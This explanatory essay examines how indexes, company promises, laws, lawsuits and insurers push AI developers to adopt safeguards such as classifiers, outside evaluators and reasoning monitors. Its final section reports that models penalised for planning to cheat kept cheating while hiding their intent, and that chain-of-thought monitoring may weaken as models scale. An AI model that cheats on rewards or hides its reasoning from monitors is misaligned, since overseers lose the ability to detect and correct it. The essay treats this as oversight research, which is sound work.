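The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades AI companies broadly on safety in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of more powerful future systems. Such grades can pressure companies that care about recruiting or their standing with regulators, but they are weak evidence that any company adopted a method because of them.

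### Promises that took effect

More specific promises have worked better. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models might help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards included its constitutional classifiers. No public disaster had forced the companies to act, and few paying customers would have asked for such filters. The companies probably acted because each had written down in advance what it would do in that situation.

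OpenAI's rules had a similar effect. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra's hacking abilities. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and added monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

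This is good evidence that promises affect what developers do, because OpenAI had made the rule 16 months before following it meant delaying a release. But the company applied it less than a month after the Hugging Face breach became public, when ignoring it would have been unusually embarrassing. The delay was also short, as OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement.

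A company can also change a promise before having to keep it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks had weakened over time without a clear justification. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pauses, and some measure risk relative to competitors. If every company may lower its standards to match the others, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise.

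The newest promises concern outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give them the kind of access an employee has. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee but is not legally binding. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

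ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the four firms may see, including unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The article suggests that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI's own statement instead says that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks nobody was forcing the company. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

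The restrictions support his complaint. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

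The promise still changed testing within about two months. Testers who once got days before a launch now have months during training. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo had called for this change because, he wrote in a post quoted by Axios, release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers to society as a whole. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to Meta.

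The code calls for each company to keep a state-of-the-art safety framework, meaning one at the forefront of research that goes beyond common practice. Safeguards must be appropriate to the risk and withstand attempts to defeat them. The code gives examples, such as filtering training data, screening requests and answers, and opening access in stages. It also lists methods that were still emerging in 2025, including ways to make a model's chain of thought transparent. OpenAI had therefore signed a code that mentioned reasoning monitors a year before it used them widely. The code doesn't require every company to use every example.

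Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be about $2 billion for a company with yearly revenue of $68 billion, which is four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

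Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, including violations of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the fine alone would hardly deter it, though the embarrassment of a public case might. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

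Whether these laws cover internal use has mattered more since July 2026, because the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test. According to The Next Web, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach. California's law explicitly requires the frameworks that companies publish to cover internal use.

It is too early to credit these laws with much adoption. When the number of frameworks doubled in 2025, the Commission had no power to fine developers, and companies had already promised in Seoul to publish them. The prospect of regulation may also have prompted companies to prepare, but the dates are not enough to separate its effect from that of the Seoul promise.

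The laws also cover only some of the failures that critics complain about, mainly severe dangers such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. A chatbot could regularly invent court cases without coming near California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The laws may therefore lead developers to adopt filters and monitors sooner, but they give developers no similar legal reason to adopt abstention.

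### Parents, prosecutors and insurers

Lawsuits can address the everyday harms that these laws don't cover. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI said the same day that it would soon introduce parental controls, and it released them 34 days later, on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. OpenAI later added a system that estimates whether a user is under 18.

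Game consoles and phones had offered parental controls for years, but ChatGPT had been available for almost three years without them. The delay can't have been mainly technical, and the timing suggests that the lawsuit ended it. However, OpenAI faced other pressures at almost the same time. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September, and senators held a hearing. No court had ruled, so OpenAI was responding to the accusation and its publicity, or to the risk of losing later.

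The case also shows that a company publicly accused in a lawsuit has a strong reason to release changes that parents and judges can see. Parental controls are such a change, but they don't repair the fault OpenAI acknowledged, which is that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. They also protect only teenagers whose parents set them up. Making a model behave well after hundreds of messages is slower work and harder to show to a jury.

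Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, went further after similar lawsuits and in late 2025 stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Because the company had many young users, the decision supports the view that liability can outweigh the wish to keep customers.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. This is close to the critics' charge that developers put scale first. A trial could reveal internal records of how managers weighed a fix against a launch date, which outsiders mostly lack. The suit came in the same week as OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators, but it probably didn't prompt them, since they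 would have taken more than a few days to negotiate.

Insurers could in principle speed up adoption by charging less to companies with better safeguards, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. But the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion doesn't reward safeguards, because it applies however reliable a company's AI is. It may still speed up adoption indirectly, if businesses that have to bear the risk themselves demand more reliable models from their suppliers.

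### The cost of hurrying

Pressure can also make things worse if a rule names a specific method, because companies may have to keep using it after something better appears. Suppose a law had required the constitutional classifiers that Anthropic published in January 2025. A year later, a company following the law to the letter would still be using almost a quarter more compute, when a newer version added about 1%.

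A rule can avoid this by setting a result, such as the share of attacks a system must block, and leaving the method open. The European code leans toward this approach, since it accepts other methods if a company can show they are at least as good. But then someone has to measure the result, and a developer can train its model to do well on a known test. A vaguer rule is also easier to keep up to date but harder to enforce.

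Under California's approach, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it is safest when the framework promises little. Writing "we will pause training" carries a legal risk that writing "we may consider a pause" avoids. The law could encourage the evasive wording that Stelling and colleagues criticised, even before anyone tests its penalties in court. A minimum standard for what a framework must contain would reduce this problem, but it would bring back some of the risk of locking in a weak method.

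Reasoning monitors show how a useful method can fail if a company applies it carelessly. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising models in training for planning to cheat didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught them to hide their intent. A company that rushed to use its monitor this way, which is the obvious next step after catching such plans, could end up with a model that still cheats but whose reasoning looks clean.

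The method may also become less useful with time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and their ability to control what they write. Better pre-training and some changes in model design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale up.

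The next model will need a reasoning monitor at least as much as today's and may be harder to watch. This gives developers a reason to adopt monitoring now, whereas they may skip a fix that the next model won't need. If monitoring works best on today's models, it would have been especially useful during the 17 months before OpenAI used it widely.
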